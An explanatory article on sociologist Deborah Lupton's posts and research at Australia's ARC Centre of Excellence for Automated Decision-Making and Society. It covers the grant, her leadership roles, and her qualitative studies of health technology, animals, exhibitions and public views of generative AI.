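# Deborah Lupton's work at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society

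## The Centre and Lupton's posts in it

Deborah Lupton is a sociologist at UNSW Sydney who studies health, medicine and digital technology. She is also a senior researcher at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S, or the Centre), an Australian research centre where social scientists, lawyers and computer scientists study decisions made wholly or partly by computers. RMIT University in Melbourne hosts the Centre, and the Australian Research Council (ARC), the government body that awards competitive research grants, funds it until August 2027. Lupton leads the Centre's work on health and its group at UNSW, and co-leads its research on people.

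Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of data and software, including AI, to make decisions or help make them, with varying human involvement. *Automated decision-making*, a glossary entry by ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, also allows for varying human involvement. The term therefore covers very different systems. One example is Cardiac AI, a medical research project (2022 to 2024) separate from the Centre. UNSW lists Lupton as its sixth chief investigator. The team set out to use deep learning, a kind of AI that finds patterns in large amounts of data, to predict which heart patients would have another cardiovascular event, though a doctor can still overrule such a prediction.

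In welfare, the best-known Australian case is robodebt, the scheme that Centrelink, the national welfare payments service, ran to find people it suspected of claiming too much. The software averaged a person's yearly income from tax records across the year's fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and raised a debt where the two differed, with little or no checking by staff. This doesn't require AI, but UNSW included robodebt among its examples of automated decision-making when it announced the Centre in October 2019. Julian Thomas, the Centre's director, takes a similarly broad view in ADM+S's *About us*, which lists both applying rules and making predictions among the things people now rely on computers to do.

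### A seven-year grant

An ARC Centre of Excellence is a large collaboration in a field that the government considers a national priority. The Australian Research Council funds organisations through this scheme, not individual researchers or teams. It expects each centre to link universities with governments and businesses, train new researchers and have some effect outside universities. The scheme excludes medical research, at least under the rules for the 2026 round in the council's *Selection Report*. If the same rule applied in 2019, it would help explain why health research at ADM+S is about how patients, professionals and the public deal with automated systems rather than testing treatments.

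The education minister, Dan Tehan, announced the Centre on 9 October 2019 (the date is from *Cooperation with the ARC Centre of Excellence*, a page by the Hans-Bredow-Institut, one of the Centre's German partners). The announced total was $71.1 million (all sums here are in Australian dollars). The federal government contributed $31.8 million, and universities and partner organisations promised the other $39.3 million in funding and in-kind support, such as staff time and facilities.

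The official grant record, the Australian Research Council's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2019), lists RMIT University as the recipient of $31,783,576. A version from July 2021, the Australian Research Council's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2021), lists $34,961,933.60. The difference is almost certainly Australia's 10 per cent goods and services tax rather than extra funding, since the second sum is exactly 10 per cent larger than the first.

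Sources disagree about when the Centre ends, and the same record gives the correct dates. The original term ran from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2026, but the Council later moved it to 27 August 2020 to 26 August 2027, still seven years. ADM+S's *Policies* and the grant's entry in Lupton's UNSW profile still give the funding period as 2020 to 2026, while UNSW's *ARC Automated Decision Making + Society* has the correct end year of 2027. The Centre started slowly, with its first full year of research in 2021. QUT's *Australian Research Council officially launches the ARC Centre of Excellence* describes the official launch, which took place at RMIT on 7 December of that year, more than fifteen months after the grant term began.

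The number of universities has changed too. UNSW counted eight in October 2019, RMIT and seven others. By May 2021 there were nine (Dela Cruz, 2021, *2020 Annual Report Published*). ADM+S's *Annual Report 2025* lists eight: RMIT, QUT, Monash, Swinburne, Melbourne, Queensland, Sydney and UNSW. Western Sydney University is no longer included, although Heather Horst, who works there, remains one of the Centre's senior researchers. The Centre had 22 partner organisations in 2021 and 20 in 2025. Its 230 members produced 211 publications in 2025, so any one researcher contributes a small share of its work.

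### Programs, focus areas, nodes and projects

ADM+S has four research programs covering the elements of an automated system: Data, Machines, Institutions and People. It also has four focus areas covering the sectors where organisations use such systems: Health, Social Services, Mobilities, and News and Media. ADM+S says it chose these sectors because decision-making technologies are already common in them, they match national research priorities, and governments and communities have long pooled resources there to manage large social risks. New and untested software is therefore entering institutions that exist to protect people from harm, where a failure can affect many people.

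Software that predicts heart attacks, for example, belongs to the Health Focus Area, but researchers in each program would study different aspects of it. Those in the Data program would look at how hospitals collect, store and share the patient records behind the prediction. Those in Machines would ask whether the software is fair and whether anyone can explain its output. Those in Institutions would examine law, standards and who is responsible for mistakes. Those in People would study how doctors and patients use the prediction or work around it, how human and automated decisions relate, and whether existing inequalities shape the result.

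A node is the part of the Centre at one member university and has no research subject of its own. The UNSW node has four Chief Investigators in different fields: Lupton, the media scholar Michael Richardson, the computer scientist Flora Salim, and Jackie Leach Scully, who directs the university's Disability Innovation Institute.

Signature projects connect these parts. They are large, run across several universities, and make up the research of the Centre's second half. ADM+S launched nine in 2024, according to its *Annual Reports*, and its 2025 list has twelve. Lupton is on the team of one that studies how automated systems affect animals and ecosystems, along with Christine Parker of the University of Melbourne and Sarah Pink of Monash.

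### Lupton's route to the Centre

Lupton came to this work from public health, with a Master of Public Health and a doctorate in the sociology of public health, according to Healthed's *Deborah Lupton*. In the decade before the Centre opened, Lupton turned to studying what people do with digital information about their own bodies and lives, in books that include *The Quantified Self* (2016), on self-tracking, *Digital Health* (2017) and *Data Selves* (2019). Grants in those years funded research on digital technology in school health and physical education, on young people's use of healthy-lifestyle technologies and, with the sociologist Mike Michael, on how Australians understand and handle their personal data. Two Swedish-funded networks, one on self-tracking and one on "re-humanising" automated decision-making, brought Lupton together with Pink, later a co-leader of the People program.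 ADM+S's *Deborah Lupton* also lists service from 2019 to 2021 on a commission of *The Lancet* and the *Financial Times* on growing up in a digital world.

### What the posts involve

Lupton is one of 18 Chief Investigators on the grant, the senior researchers who share responsibility for the research. ADM+S says Chief Investigators "lead and drive" the programs and focus areas. Its *Chief Investigators* list had grown to 22 names by June 2026, after the Centre promoted three people to the role in November 2025. The grant goes to RMIT, so the title doesn't give its holder money to spend personally.

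As node leader, Lupton heads the UNSW group. In 2019 UNSW used the word "convene" for this role, which suggests coordination more than command, and it has not published a list of the node leader's powers. A rule from 2025 also suggests a coordinating role. ADM+S required cross-node interview panels or supervision arrangements for every position and scholarship it funded, which limits what one university's group can decide alone.

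Lupton, Horst and Pink lead the People program. UNSW's 2019 announcement named only Lupton as its leader, but the post was shared from the start. Pink spoke of co-leading the program in Monash University's *Monash researchers to explore automated decision-making technologies in new ARC centre*, which dates from the same weeks. A finding from the program is therefore not necessarily Lupton's, and crediting it to anyone requires checking who ran the study.

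Lupton is the only leader of the Health Focus Area. Of her posts, this one has the clearest subject and, on paper, the most room to set a direction, though its formal powers are again unclear. ADM+S presents the focus areas as places where researchers from the four programs find cases to study and work with outside organisations, so the leader's influence probably lies in choosing topics and partners. Focus areas also supply themes for the Centre's yearly programme. Social Services supplied the theme in 2025, and Health was to supply it for the annual symposium planned for 2026. The project team on animals and ecosystems, which included Lupton, was to curate the symposium, with an emphasis on AI and the health of the planet.

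ADM+S spells out what members decide only for the Executive Committee, which oversees the Centre's strategy and operations. Its remit includes research projects, staffing, membership, budgets, outreach and training. Lupton was one of its 16 members in the 2025 report, so she has a say in how the Centre spends its money and whom it employs. Thomas and the associate director, Jean Burgess, were co-chairs. Horst was also a member, but Pink was not. Lupton was not on the editorial committee, which oversees the Centre's working papers.

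The table sets out the earliest and latest dated records of each post.

| Post | Earliest record | Latest record |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Investigator | UNSW, October 2019 | ADM+S, June 2026 |
| Leader of the UNSW node | UNSW, October 2019 | UNSW, April 2026 |
| Leader of the Health Focus Area | UNSW, October 2019 | ADM+S, June 2026 |
| Co-leader of the People program | UNSW, October 2019 | ADM+S, June 2026 |
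| Member of the Executive Committee | ADM+S, report for 2025 | ADM+S, report for 2025 |

Lupton thus held the first four posts in the spring or middle of 2026. The committee seat is certain only for 2025, the year the report covers. Lupton very likely still holds all five posts in December 2026, when the grant has under nine months left, but this is inferred from records at least six months old.

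### The aims of the Health Focus Area

In 2019, UNSW described Lupton's task as finding out how "health consumers" (patients and other users of health services) and healthcare providers understand automated decision-making and fit it into their everyday lives. Lupton spoke mainly about monitoring the technology, saying that more systems would arrive over the Centre's seven years and that its researchers would keep "a very close eye on what is going on".

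The published aims are broader. ADM+S says the focus area monitors the introduction of ADM into healthcare and public health, in Australia and elsewhere, so that its use is ethical and inclusive and benefits all social groups. ADM+S acknowledges that developers and health services hope the technology will bring easier access to care, better diagnosis and prediction of disease, improved treatment protocols and care suited to each patient.

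ADM+S sets two groups of risks against these hopes. Consumer and industry organisations, including some of the Centre's partners, have warned that patients may lose trust in their care, find it harder to get, or be unable to learn how a decision about them was reached. ADM+S adds that automated systems could widen health inequalities and further marginalise people with disabilities or stigmatised conditions. It presents these risks as reasons for doing the research, not as results.

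Two of the Centre's 20 formal partners work directly in health. The Consumers Health Forum of Australia represents patients and other users of health services, and Bendigo Health runs hospital and community services in regional Victoria. ADM+S also names the National Association of People with HIV Australia as a collaborator, which is directly relevant to the Centre's concern about stigmatised conditions. Another collaborator, the Victorian health promotion body VicHealth, is a partner in the Australian Ad Observatory, a signature project on online advertising. Lupton is not on that project's research team.

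Lupton's leadership of the Health focus area is also not evidence that she ran the projects ADM+S lists under Health, which are those the Centre considers relevant to the subject. Some have an obvious connection, such as a study of how public and private bodies collect and use data about people's sex lives. Others deal with public interest litigation, the cooling of data centres or pricing algorithms in consumer insurance.

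## Research on health and everyday life

Lupton's research at the Centre is largely qualitative. It interprets what people say in interviews and group discussions, or what they draw and make, and does not measure how common their experiences are. Most of it is about how people use digital technology when they are ill, want health information or are trying to look after themselves.

Some of Lupton's work on these subjects falls outside the Centre. A publication counts as Centre research if it acknowledges the grant, number CE200100005, or if ADM+S lists it among its own publications. *Enacting intimacy and sociality at a distance in the COVID-19 crisis* probably doesn't meet that test. For this study of technology in people's homes, Lupton, Ash Watson and Mike Michael visited different parts of Sydney and asked people to walk around their homes, show the household's devices and explain how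 they used them. People also drew maps, which gave the researchers more to ask about. The study was part of a wider project on how Sydney residents use technology and understand the data it produces, which closely matches the separate grant on personal data that UNSW lists for Lupton and Michael in 2019 and 2020. *How Women Use Digital Technologies for Health* (Lupton and Maslen, 2019) used interviews and focus groups to find out which technologies Australian women found most helpful. It came out the year before the Centre's grant began, so Lupton brought these methods to the Centre.

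For 2025, ADM+S lists at least seven publications by Lupton on health or self-care, most of them with co-authors. Only one has AI in its title, and none mentions automated decisions. The rest deal with self-tracking, health apps, online therapy, health information and the things autistic people use for support. Some of this fits the Centre's broad definition of ADM. A watch that turns a pulse reading into a sleep score may help its wearer decide whether to rest. A video call with a therapist fits the definition much less well. Lupton's health research is better described as research on digital technology in general, including automation.

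### What people do with automation

*Everyday Automation* (Pink, Berg and colleagues, 2022) sets out the thinking behind much of this work. Lupton edited the book with Sarah Pink, Martin Berg and Minna Ruckenstein, co-wrote its introduction with them and wrote one of its 14 chapters. It is only partly a Centre book, because it grew out of a Melbourne workshop funded by a Swedish foundation. The Centre's grant supported Lupton's and Pink's editing. Nickels (2022) announced the book for the Centre that May in *New book*.

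The editors begin by complaining that public discussion of automation focuses on serious failures, such as robodebt or the British exam results that an algorithm marked down in 2020, and on hopes that automation will save lives, while ordinary uses get very little attention. A review also titled *Everyday Automation* (dos Santos Maia, 2023) gives predictive text on phones as an example of ordinary use. Lupton's 2021 analysis of Australian newspaper coverage from 1997 to 2021 supports the complaint. It found that newspapers seldom used the term "automated decision-making", and when they did, they wrote more often about scandals and failures than about benefits.

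The editors argue that researchers, journalists and industry focus too much on how automation affects people and too little on what people do with it. They reason that every automated system depends on the engineers who design it, the workers who keep it running behind the scenes, the organisations that buy it, and the users who may or may not fit it into their routines. These people have their own purposes, which differ from place to place, and many systems keep changing after their release, so nobody can work out a system's effects from its design. The editors conclude that such systems need "ongoing stabilisation, repair and care", by which they mean the continuing work of keeping people and software working together.

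The evidence comes from case studies, nearly all by researchers other than Lupton. Heather Horst and Sheba Mohammid interviewed women in the United States and Trinidad about the Echo Look, an Amazon device that used machine learning to help people decide what to wear. Its model could not personalise advice finely enough for something like fashion. Jakob Svensson studied a Swedish newsroom where journalists, editors, marketing staff and developers negotiated over a news-ranking algorithm, often at a weekly coffee meeting. In the chapter closest to Lupton's field, Magnus Bergquist and Bertil Rolandsson found healthcare professionals who had brought automated tools into their own work, helping to design them, trying them out and using them where they thought them relevant.

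Other chapters describe people with much less choice. In Neil Selwyn's chapter, Australian teachers could see that the facial recognition system being brought into their classrooms was of little use, but those who introduced it had bypassed them. Lupton's chapter describes a similar lack of choice under digital surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments and health authorities used new technologies to monitor people and limit their movements, and they treated the emergency as sufficient justification. Lupton argues that the promises made for these systems did not account for differences in how people lived, and that the systems sometimes made existing inequalities worse.

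These cases support the claim that a system's design doesn't determine its effects, since a few good counterexamples are enough to establish that. They don't show that everyday use generally matters more than design, or that people can usually adapt a system that harms them. A nurse or doctor who chose a tool can stop using it, but a person with a robodebt notice could not correct the calculation that produced it. The editors accept that technology companies and some other users of data are powerful, but they object to critics who write as if that power worked the same way everywhere. They point out that robodebt could not happen under Finland's benefit system, at least for now. That is a fair reply, but it also means that law and administration, not the inventiveness of people on benefits, provided part of the protection.

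Another limit is that the book's editors let each contributor define AI and ADM to fit the case, because they want to start from what a system does in practice. This suits close description but makes it hard to draw general conclusions from the chapters, since a thermostat, a news-ranking algorithm and a pandemic tracking system may have little in common beyond being called "automated".

### Long COVID, therapy at home and health information

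In 2025, Sazana Jayadeva and Lupton published two articles on people who track their own Long COVID, the symptoms that persist after a COVID-19 infection. The first covers the benefits and limitations of self-tracking, which Jayadeva and Lupton call "a gift and a curse". The second is about epistemic injustice, a philosopher's term for treating someone unfairly as a source of knowledge, as when a doctor discounts what a patient reports. Jayadeva and Lupton treat self-tracking and online patient groups as ways for patients to challenge this.

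Long COVID is a good test of the argument in *Everyday Automation*. Companies sell fitness trackers mainly to people who want to exercise more or sleep better. Someone with a poorly understood illness can use the same device to build up a record to bring to an appointment, a purpose its designers may not have had in mind. The record can help a patient whose doctor is sceptical, but keeping it also means that the patient does more of the work of managing the illness.

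Marjo Kolehmainen and Lupton studied teletherapy, or therapy at a distance, and paid attention to the home as well as the software. Whether a session works may depend on having a room with a door that shuts. Lupton, Watson and Vaughan Wozniak-O'Connor used visual methods to study health information. They took a more-than-human approach, which considers people together with the animals, places, objects and technologies they live with. They also considered the senses, so they treated health information as much more than text on a screen. Lupton was the sole author of an article on how generative AI (software that produces text or images) influences the health of people and the planet.

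Lupton wrote four of these five articles with others, and another researcher is first author of three, so the findings on Long COVID and teletherapy are at least as much Jayadeva's and Kolehmainen's as hers.

### From twelve interviews to a conclusion

Megan Rose, a research fellow at UNSW, and Lupton interviewed 12 autistic Australians about the non-human supports they relied on, which could be objects, services or animals. ADM+S's *New study explores how autistic adults use non-human supports for wellbeing* (2025) describes the study as autistic-led. The interviews covered entertainment, social connection, special interests, recovery from burnout, sensory difficulties and general wellbeing. Participants then imagined an ideal new support for themselves.

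Soft toys and playful decorations helped some participants, but they worried that other people would find these childish or unprofessional. Their ideal supports included workplaces where taking a sensory break is normal, planning tools designed for autistic adults, and community hubs that combine plants, crafts and company.

Rose and Lupton then gave the interview transcripts, with identifying details removed, to Sarah Firth, an autistic illustrator. Firth drew a portrait of each participant without seeing or meeting them, showing the person's difficulties, ways of coping and special interests. The published booklet puts each portrait next to a plain-language account of what that person said. This protects the participants and makes the results easy to read, but it also adds Firth's interpretation to Rose and Lupton's.

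The researchers concluded that autistic people are inventive in making their surroundings comfortable, and that workplaces and services should respect this instead of treating autism only as a set of deficits. This follows fairly directly from the interviews. If a soft toy helps someone and the main drawback is a colleague's opinion of it, changing that opinion is a sensible remedy. The wish for planning tools made for autistic adults also suggests that existing tools were designed for other users.

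However, Rose and Lupton's approach influenced the answers, because they chose to look for strengths as well as difficulties, and people who are asked what helps them will talk about that. The study doesn't show how many autistic adults have found good supports, or how many have looked and failed. Automation isn't its main subject either, so readers can learn more from it about how Lupton works than about automated decisions.

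### Critical Capabilities for Inclusive AI

Lupton has a much smaller part in another project related to health. ADM+S's *Critical Capabilities for Inclusive AI* describes a signature project on the knowledge and skills people need if everyone is to benefit from AI. "Inclusive" here also means that people can take part in designing AI systems or respond when an organisation introduces one. Researchers, partner organisations and members of the public can try out and evaluate new tools in the project's AI Capabilities Lab. Partners include the Australian Red Cross, Telstra and the public broadcaster ABC, and the National Association of People with HIV Australia is a collaborator.

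Anthony McCosker, Julian Thomas and Kath Albury lead the project, and ADM+S also names Paul Henman as a co-leader in its longer list of projects. Lupton is a Chief Investigator on the team of 34, but ADM+S names her in the same list as a co-leader of the project on animals and ecosystems.

The project's 2025 report, *Critical capabilities for inclusive AI*, has 14 authors, with McCosker first, and Lupton is not one of them. Its main finding is that general principles and technical fixes aren't enough to make AI inclusive. Someone also has to adapt a tool to a particular community, often an intermediary such as a community organisation or a public library, which the report calls a "capability converter". This finding resembles the point about repair and care in *Everyday Automation*, but it is more practical because it identifies who does the work and therefore whom a funder could support.

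### Small studies and large surveys

One objection to research like Lupton's is that 12 people can't show how common anything is. People who agree to a long interview are rarely a random sample. Even if these 12 were, and six of them held some view, the true share in the population could plausibly be anywhere between about 21 and 79 per cent. If one person in ten held a view, 28 per cent of such samples would include no one who held it.

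The usual reply is that researchers use interviews to find out what a view consists of and why someone holds it, including reasons they would not have thought to put in a questionnaire. An experience that a quarter of people share has a 97 per cent chance of turning up at least once among 12 randomly chosen people. A small study can thus be good at discovering which experiences people have, even if it is useless for measuring how common they are.

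Two Australian surveys on AI and health, neither of them by the Centre, help test both positions. *Use of ChatGPT to obtain health information in Australia, 2024* reports a survey that Ayre, Cvejic and McCaffery ran in June 2024. They recruited from a nationally representative panel and, as they explain in *Prevalence of ChatGPT use in a nationally representative Australian community sample*, weighted the answers to match the Australian population. They estimated that 9.9 per cent of adults, about 1.9 million people, had asked ChatGPT a health question in the previous six months. Of those who knew of ChatGPT but hadn't recently used it this way, 38.8 per cent were considering it. Interviews can't produce population estimates like these. The figures are now old, and they probably underestimated the use of AI for health information even in 2024, because the survey left out rival tools such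 as Gemini and Copilot.

The second survey is larger than any interview study but much less representative. For *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) surveyed 275 Australians. Monash University's *Understanding Health Consumer Perspectives of AI in Digital Health in Australia* lists the Digital Health Cooperative Research Centre, where Ling works, as the funder. Of the participants, 71 per cent had a university degree, and nearly half used AI for other purposes at least once a day. Only 6.5 per cent were 65 or older, although older people generally see doctors more often. The survey's percentages therefore describe the participants more reliably than they describe Australians in general.

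About 60 per cent of that group thought AI would improve the quality of healthcare, but 63 per cent worried that its errors could put their health at risk. Only 16 per cent had high or very high trust in AI. Participants also compared two summaries of a medical consultation, one by a clinician and one by AI. They strongly preferred the AI summary for quality, empathy and usefulness, but their guesses about which one AI had written were close to chance. It would be hard to get this result from open-ended interviews, because it depends on everyone judging the same two texts.

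Human checking drew the strongest agreement, with 88 per cent saying they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed an AI summary before they saw it. Monash's summary of the project calls such oversight "non-negotiable", but the answers don't show that people would refuse an unchecked summary, and 68 per cent would rather have an AI summary than none. A large sample doesn't prevent this kind of overinterpretation. An interviewer could have asked what people would do if no doctor were available.

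Ayre's survey is a better example for defenders of interviews. It found that people born in non-English-speaking countries used ChatGPT more for health, but not why. The survey team suggested in InSight+ (2025), an online magazine of the *Medical Journal of Australia*, that these people might be using it to translate health information. That would carry its own risk, because these tools are generally less accurate in languages other than English. The survey's list of possible future uses ran from working out symptoms to interpreting test results but did not include translation, which a dozen interviews might well have shown was needed.

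Surveys can also ask for reasons. Zhou and colleagues invited written comments, which help explain why so many answers on trust fell in the middle. One participant had little trust in AI but trusted healthcare providers to choose an ethical system. Unlike a comment box, though, an interviewer can ask a follow-up question or watch someone use a device.

The surveys also lend some support to *Everyday Automation*. OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general chatbot, but by mid-2024 nearly two million Australians had used it for health information. OpenAI released a dedicated product, ChatGPT Health, in early 2026, though InSight+ (2026) reported in March that it was not yet available in Australia. People were therefore using ChatGPT for health before the company designed a product for that purpose, as the book would lead one to expect. Ayre's figures show this on a larger scale than the book's case studies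 could. Lupton's methods are suited to studying why migrants in particular turn to ChatGPT, but none of the seven health publications that ADM+S lists for 2025 is devoted to that question.

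## Research on animals, environments and public exhibitions

Lupton's research on animals and ecosystems grew out of her work on health. A fitness watch can record a fast pulse but not the bushfire smoke that may have caused it, so a researcher who looks only at the watch and its wearer will miss the smoke. In *Embodying social science research*, Lupton (2023) applies the more-than-human approach to health, arguing that people should recognise how closely their health depends on the ecologies they belong to, especially at a time of climate change, extreme weather and biodiversity loss.

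Automation affects those ecologies because people use it to monitor animals, plants, air, water and soil, and because the computers that run it consume electricity and water and end up as waste. ADM+S (2026) gives both as reasons to study human and "planetary" health together. It also raises questions of justice for other species, which implies that animals matter for their own sake as well as for what they do for people.

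People clearly need clean air and water, but the size of automation's effects is harder to establish. A data centre certainly affects its surroundings. Finding out whether it harms anyone's health takes engineers and epidemiologists, and Lupton's qualitative methods can't settle it. The approach also makes health a very broad subject, which may be why ADM+S lists a project on cooling data centres under Health.

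### The Internet of Animals

In *The Internet of Animals*, Lupton (2023) examines digital devices and media involving pets, livestock, wildlife and feral animals. The title plays on "the Internet of Things", the term for everyday objects that send and receive data. The book covers subjects from animal pictures on social media to animal-like robots used as companions or carers. Lupton argues that digital devices and media have strengthened people's relationships with animals but can also reduce animals to objects for entertainment, therapy or profit.

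The technologies Lupton includes are not all single-purpose, and radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips for livestock can be used both to care for animals and to profit from them. The chip usually sits in an ear tag and needs no battery. When the animal passes a reader, the reader's radio signal powers the chip, which sends back an identification number. Software uses the number to find the animal's record, where the farmer may keep its weight, treatments and movements. A farmer with hundreds of cattle can then notice that one is losing weight and call a vet. The farmer can also use the records to rank the herd by expected profit and send the slowest growers to slaughter. If software recommends which ones to send, that is automated decision-making in the Centre's sense, even though the decision is about an animal.

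One objection is that farmers treated animals as property long before they had chips. They used brands and paper herd books for much the same purposes, so the chip may only have made an old relationship more efficient. Lupton's claim that digital technologies are bringing major changes therefore needs a comparison with earlier practices. The argument is also hard to test, because it says devices can either strengthen or degrade a relationship, and almost any case fits that. It is more useful as a prompt to ask whether and how a particular device benefits the animal.

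### More-than-Human Wellbeing

Two months after the book came out, Lupton and three colleagues opened an exhibition at UNSW's main library. *More-than-Human Wellbeing* ran from 22 May to 18 August 2023, according to UNSW Library's *More-than-Human Wellbeing* (2023). It presented ideas and findings from several of the group's studies to people who probably wouldn't read the journal articles. Its main point was that people learn about their bodies from the natural world as well as from apps and devices. In UNSW's *New exhibition project inspires us to rethink our relationship with digital health*, Lupton also accepts that digital data can help people understand and improve their health.

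Lupton curated the exhibition, a job she had never done before, and developed the ideas for the artworks. Vaughan Wozniak-O'Connor, whom the Centre had hired for his training in art, design and curation, turned her ideas into objects and mounted the show. Megan Rose made an installation called *Silken Anatomies*, and Ash Watson, who makes zines (small self-published booklets), was the team's fourth member. An independent filmmaker made a short film with spoken responses from one of the group's research projects, which the team had developed with Health Consumers New South Wales. The Centre's grant paid for most of the exhibition and the research behind it.

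Visitors could touch the artworks, reach into four "feely boxes", labelled earth, fire, water and air, and consider how the hidden objects made them feel. Wozniak-O'Connor and Lupton's works included *More-than-Digital Data Cloud* (2022), which they made from walnut, plywood and salvaged fibreboard etched with a laser. According to its label (UNSW Library, 2023), the title is a play on cloud computing. The piece shows digital data in the shape of a cloud, together with other information that people collect to improve their health.

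The evidence of the exhibition's effect is limited. Lupton quotes three written comments from visitors. One had thought about how they picture their own health and how that connects with nature, which is close to what the team hoped for. Another enjoyed the art, the smells and the feely boxes. The third wrote a short poem about holding back tears and needing "a dose of nature". Some visitors clearly responded strongly, but people who leave comments are often those most moved by a show, and Lupton, as curator, chose which comments to quote. None of the three mentions automated systems, although the Centre holds exhibitions to improve public understanding of new digital technologies.

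Teachers' interest is slightly better evidence. At their own request, colleagues used the exhibition in courses on subjects including environmental science, data visualisation and digital media, so they must have thought it worth class time. The team also took a smaller version to a public policy summit, where, Lupton told ADM+S (2023), they talked to policymakers about using exhibitions to engage the community. This doesn't show that the team influenced the policymakers.

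### The ecosystems project

Lupton shares the leadership of the Centre's largest effort on these subjects, the signature project ADM, Ecosystems and Multispecies Relationships, with Christine Parker, Sarah Pink, Michael Richardson and Yolande Strengers. The project covers delivery drones, smart farming, smart garbage trucks and bioacoustics (identifying animals from recordings of their sounds).

The work is in four packages, and ADM+S does not assign them to particular leaders:

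- Automated Sustainability and Conservation
- Multi Species and More-Than-Human Relationships
- ADM, Everyday Life and Net Zero Transitions
- ADM+S Ecosystems Playbook

Other members of the 16-person team did much of the work that ADM+S reports for 2025. Mardi Reardon-Smith, a research fellow at Monash, did fieldwork on the use of AI and automated technologies to manage feral cats. Most publications from this fieldwork have yet to appear. Feral cats kill native animals, so a device that detects them may protect some animals by helping people kill others. This is a hard test for more-than-human thinking, because knowing that all these lives are connected doesn't settle which to put first.

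The filmmaker Jeni Lee began producing *Entangled*, a documentary about whether data and code can help protect the living world. It follows the marine scientist Olaf Meynecke's work with humpback whales, and Watch on Nature, a platform that members of the public use to expose deforestation.

The Ecosystems Playbook is the part of the project that governments and companies could use most directly. ADM+S described it in the project summary as a toolkit for considering whether Australia could have laws, policies and standards for assessing the environmental impact of automated systems, and in the progress report for December 2025 as a guide to governing environmental data. These are different problems. An impact assessment might estimate how much water a data centre will use before anyone builds it, while a rule on environmental data might limit who can see the location of a rare orchid. One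 document could cover both, but the 2025 fieldwork seems closer to the second, as it included interviews that grew out of a talk on AI and data governance in citizen science. More interviews, with environmental organisations, were due in 2026. The Centre's grant ends in August 2027, so the team will have little time to find out whether anyone uses the finished guide.

### Focus groups on generative AI

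Lupton's own part in the project is clearest in the research on what Australians think of generative AI. In mid-2025, the UNSW group held online focus groups with adults from a range of backgrounds, in cities and regional areas. Lupton is the first author of an article that almost certainly draws on these focus groups, written with Bronwyn Bailey-Charteris, a research fellow at UNSW.

Lupton and Bailey-Charteris (2026), in *'You can't put the cat back in the bag once it's out'*, report that nearly all participants had tried generative AI and that many used it routinely. Participants described it as ordinary software that saved time at home and at work. Most knew that it often got things wrong and needed checking, but this didn't seem to trouble them much. They worried more about scams, fake information, privacy and people losing the ability to think critically. They also felt powerless to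 avoid it, because technology companies, and sometimes employers and educational institutions, were pushing them to use it.

A second article covers the environment. The researchers combined discussion with pictures and creative exercises about the future (ADM+S, *Australians aware of AI's environmental costs*, 2026). According to Bailey-Charteris in *Public Understandings of AI*, the exercises helped people think through the supply chain behind generative AI, including data centres, energy, water and electronic waste.

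Participants generally knew from the news or social media that AI uses a lot of electricity and water, but few had connected this with their own use. Many had never thought about the buildings and equipment involved, and one had pictured AI as "a tiny thing in your phone". Australia has more than 270 data centres, mostly in Sydney and Melbourne, so some participants probably lived near one. Lupton told ADM+S that people can't truly understand generative AI's effects on nature until they know that "cloud computing" takes place in data centres, cables and transmission towers. She and Wozniak-O'Connor had used the same cloud metaphor in the exhibition three years earlier to make a point about health information.

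When the researchers showed pictures of server farms and electronic waste dumps, participants' views changed quickly. Several said they were reconsidering how often they used AI, particularly for trivial tasks. ADM+S counts this shift among the study's most significant findings, but it is weak evidence that information changes behaviour. The researchers chose striking pictures and asked for reactions soon afterwards, in a group, where people may say what seems expected of them. They would need to follow up with the same people some weeks later to know whether anyone used AI less.

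ADM+S summarises the results with words such as "many", "few" and "several" rather than counts, and Lupton and Bailey-Charteris call their study exploratory. In the headline of its announcement, ADM+S nevertheless generalises from the participants to "Australians", which focus groups cannot support.

A more serious problem is that ADM+S doesn't correct the comparisons people remembered best, though it does call them "claims". One was that a single prompt is enough to kill a tree, and another was that generating a sentence is like pouring five litres of water down the drain. The first is absurd if taken literally, since at a billion prompts a day, chatbots would kill about 365 billion trees a year, roughly an eighth of all the trees on Earth. The second is also far too high, since published estimates for a typical answer are in millilitres. ADM+S concludes that environmental communication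 should be more vivid and relatable, but its own examples show that vivid comparisons can also spread false beliefs.

In one article ADM+S recommends more public education, but in the other, participants said they felt unable to avoid AI even when they had doubts about it. Someone whose employer expects them to use a chatbot can do little with information about how much water it uses. If that feeling is common, decisions by companies and governments about where to build data centres and how to power them probably matter more than individuals' efforts to use AI less.

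### Collages and the 2026 symposium

Lupton has also turned the environmental research into art, this time working alone. In *Visualising Generative AI with Collage*, Lupton (2026) explains that the idea came from the striking language she read in academic articles, news stories and activists' reports on generative AI. She took screenshots of words and phrases, such as "parasitic computation" and "degenerative AI", and combined them with her own photographs or old pictures from public archives. One collage is a "found poem" that joins lines from internet articles to extracts from people's accounts of living through bushfires, floods and other extreme weather.

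In the booklet, which the Centre's grant funded, Lupton describes remixing old images as a form of resistance and aims to draw attention to the "exploitative and extractive ethos" of the large AI companies. The work was modelled partly on Better Images of AI, an initiative that asks artists to replace glowing brains and humanoid robots with pictures of AI in real surroundings. Some of Lupton's collages fit that aim loosely. In one, three black servers stand in a Japanese landscape under a cloud of dark smoke. Servers don't normally give off smoke, though a power station that supplies them may. Lupton writes that companies often build data centres in pristine places, but most of Australia's are in its two largest cities. The collages are good at making people feel that computing has harmful physical effects, but they are a poor guide to where those effects occur.

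The Centre's 2026 symposium, "Automated Human and Planetary Health", brought this environmental research together with the Centre's work on healthcare. In its call for submissions, ADM+S (2026) defined health as including both people and ecosystems. It invited papers, workshops and demonstrations of creative methods, and encouraged sessions that included patients and other users of health services. ADM+S scheduled the event for 27 to 29 October at Monash University's Caulfield campus, with free registration and an online option.

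The event very likely went ahead. Registration had opened, and ADM+S (2026) updated the listing two weeks before the start with no sign of cancellation. Lupton is confirmed as an organiser and is listed first of nine. The ecosystems project was originally going to curate the event, but only Lupton and Bailey-Charteris came from that project's team. Three of the other organisers, Anthony McCosker, Kath Albury and Nicholas Carah, work on the Centre's projects on inclusive AI or online advertising.

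## Lupton's part in Australian debate on governing automated decisions

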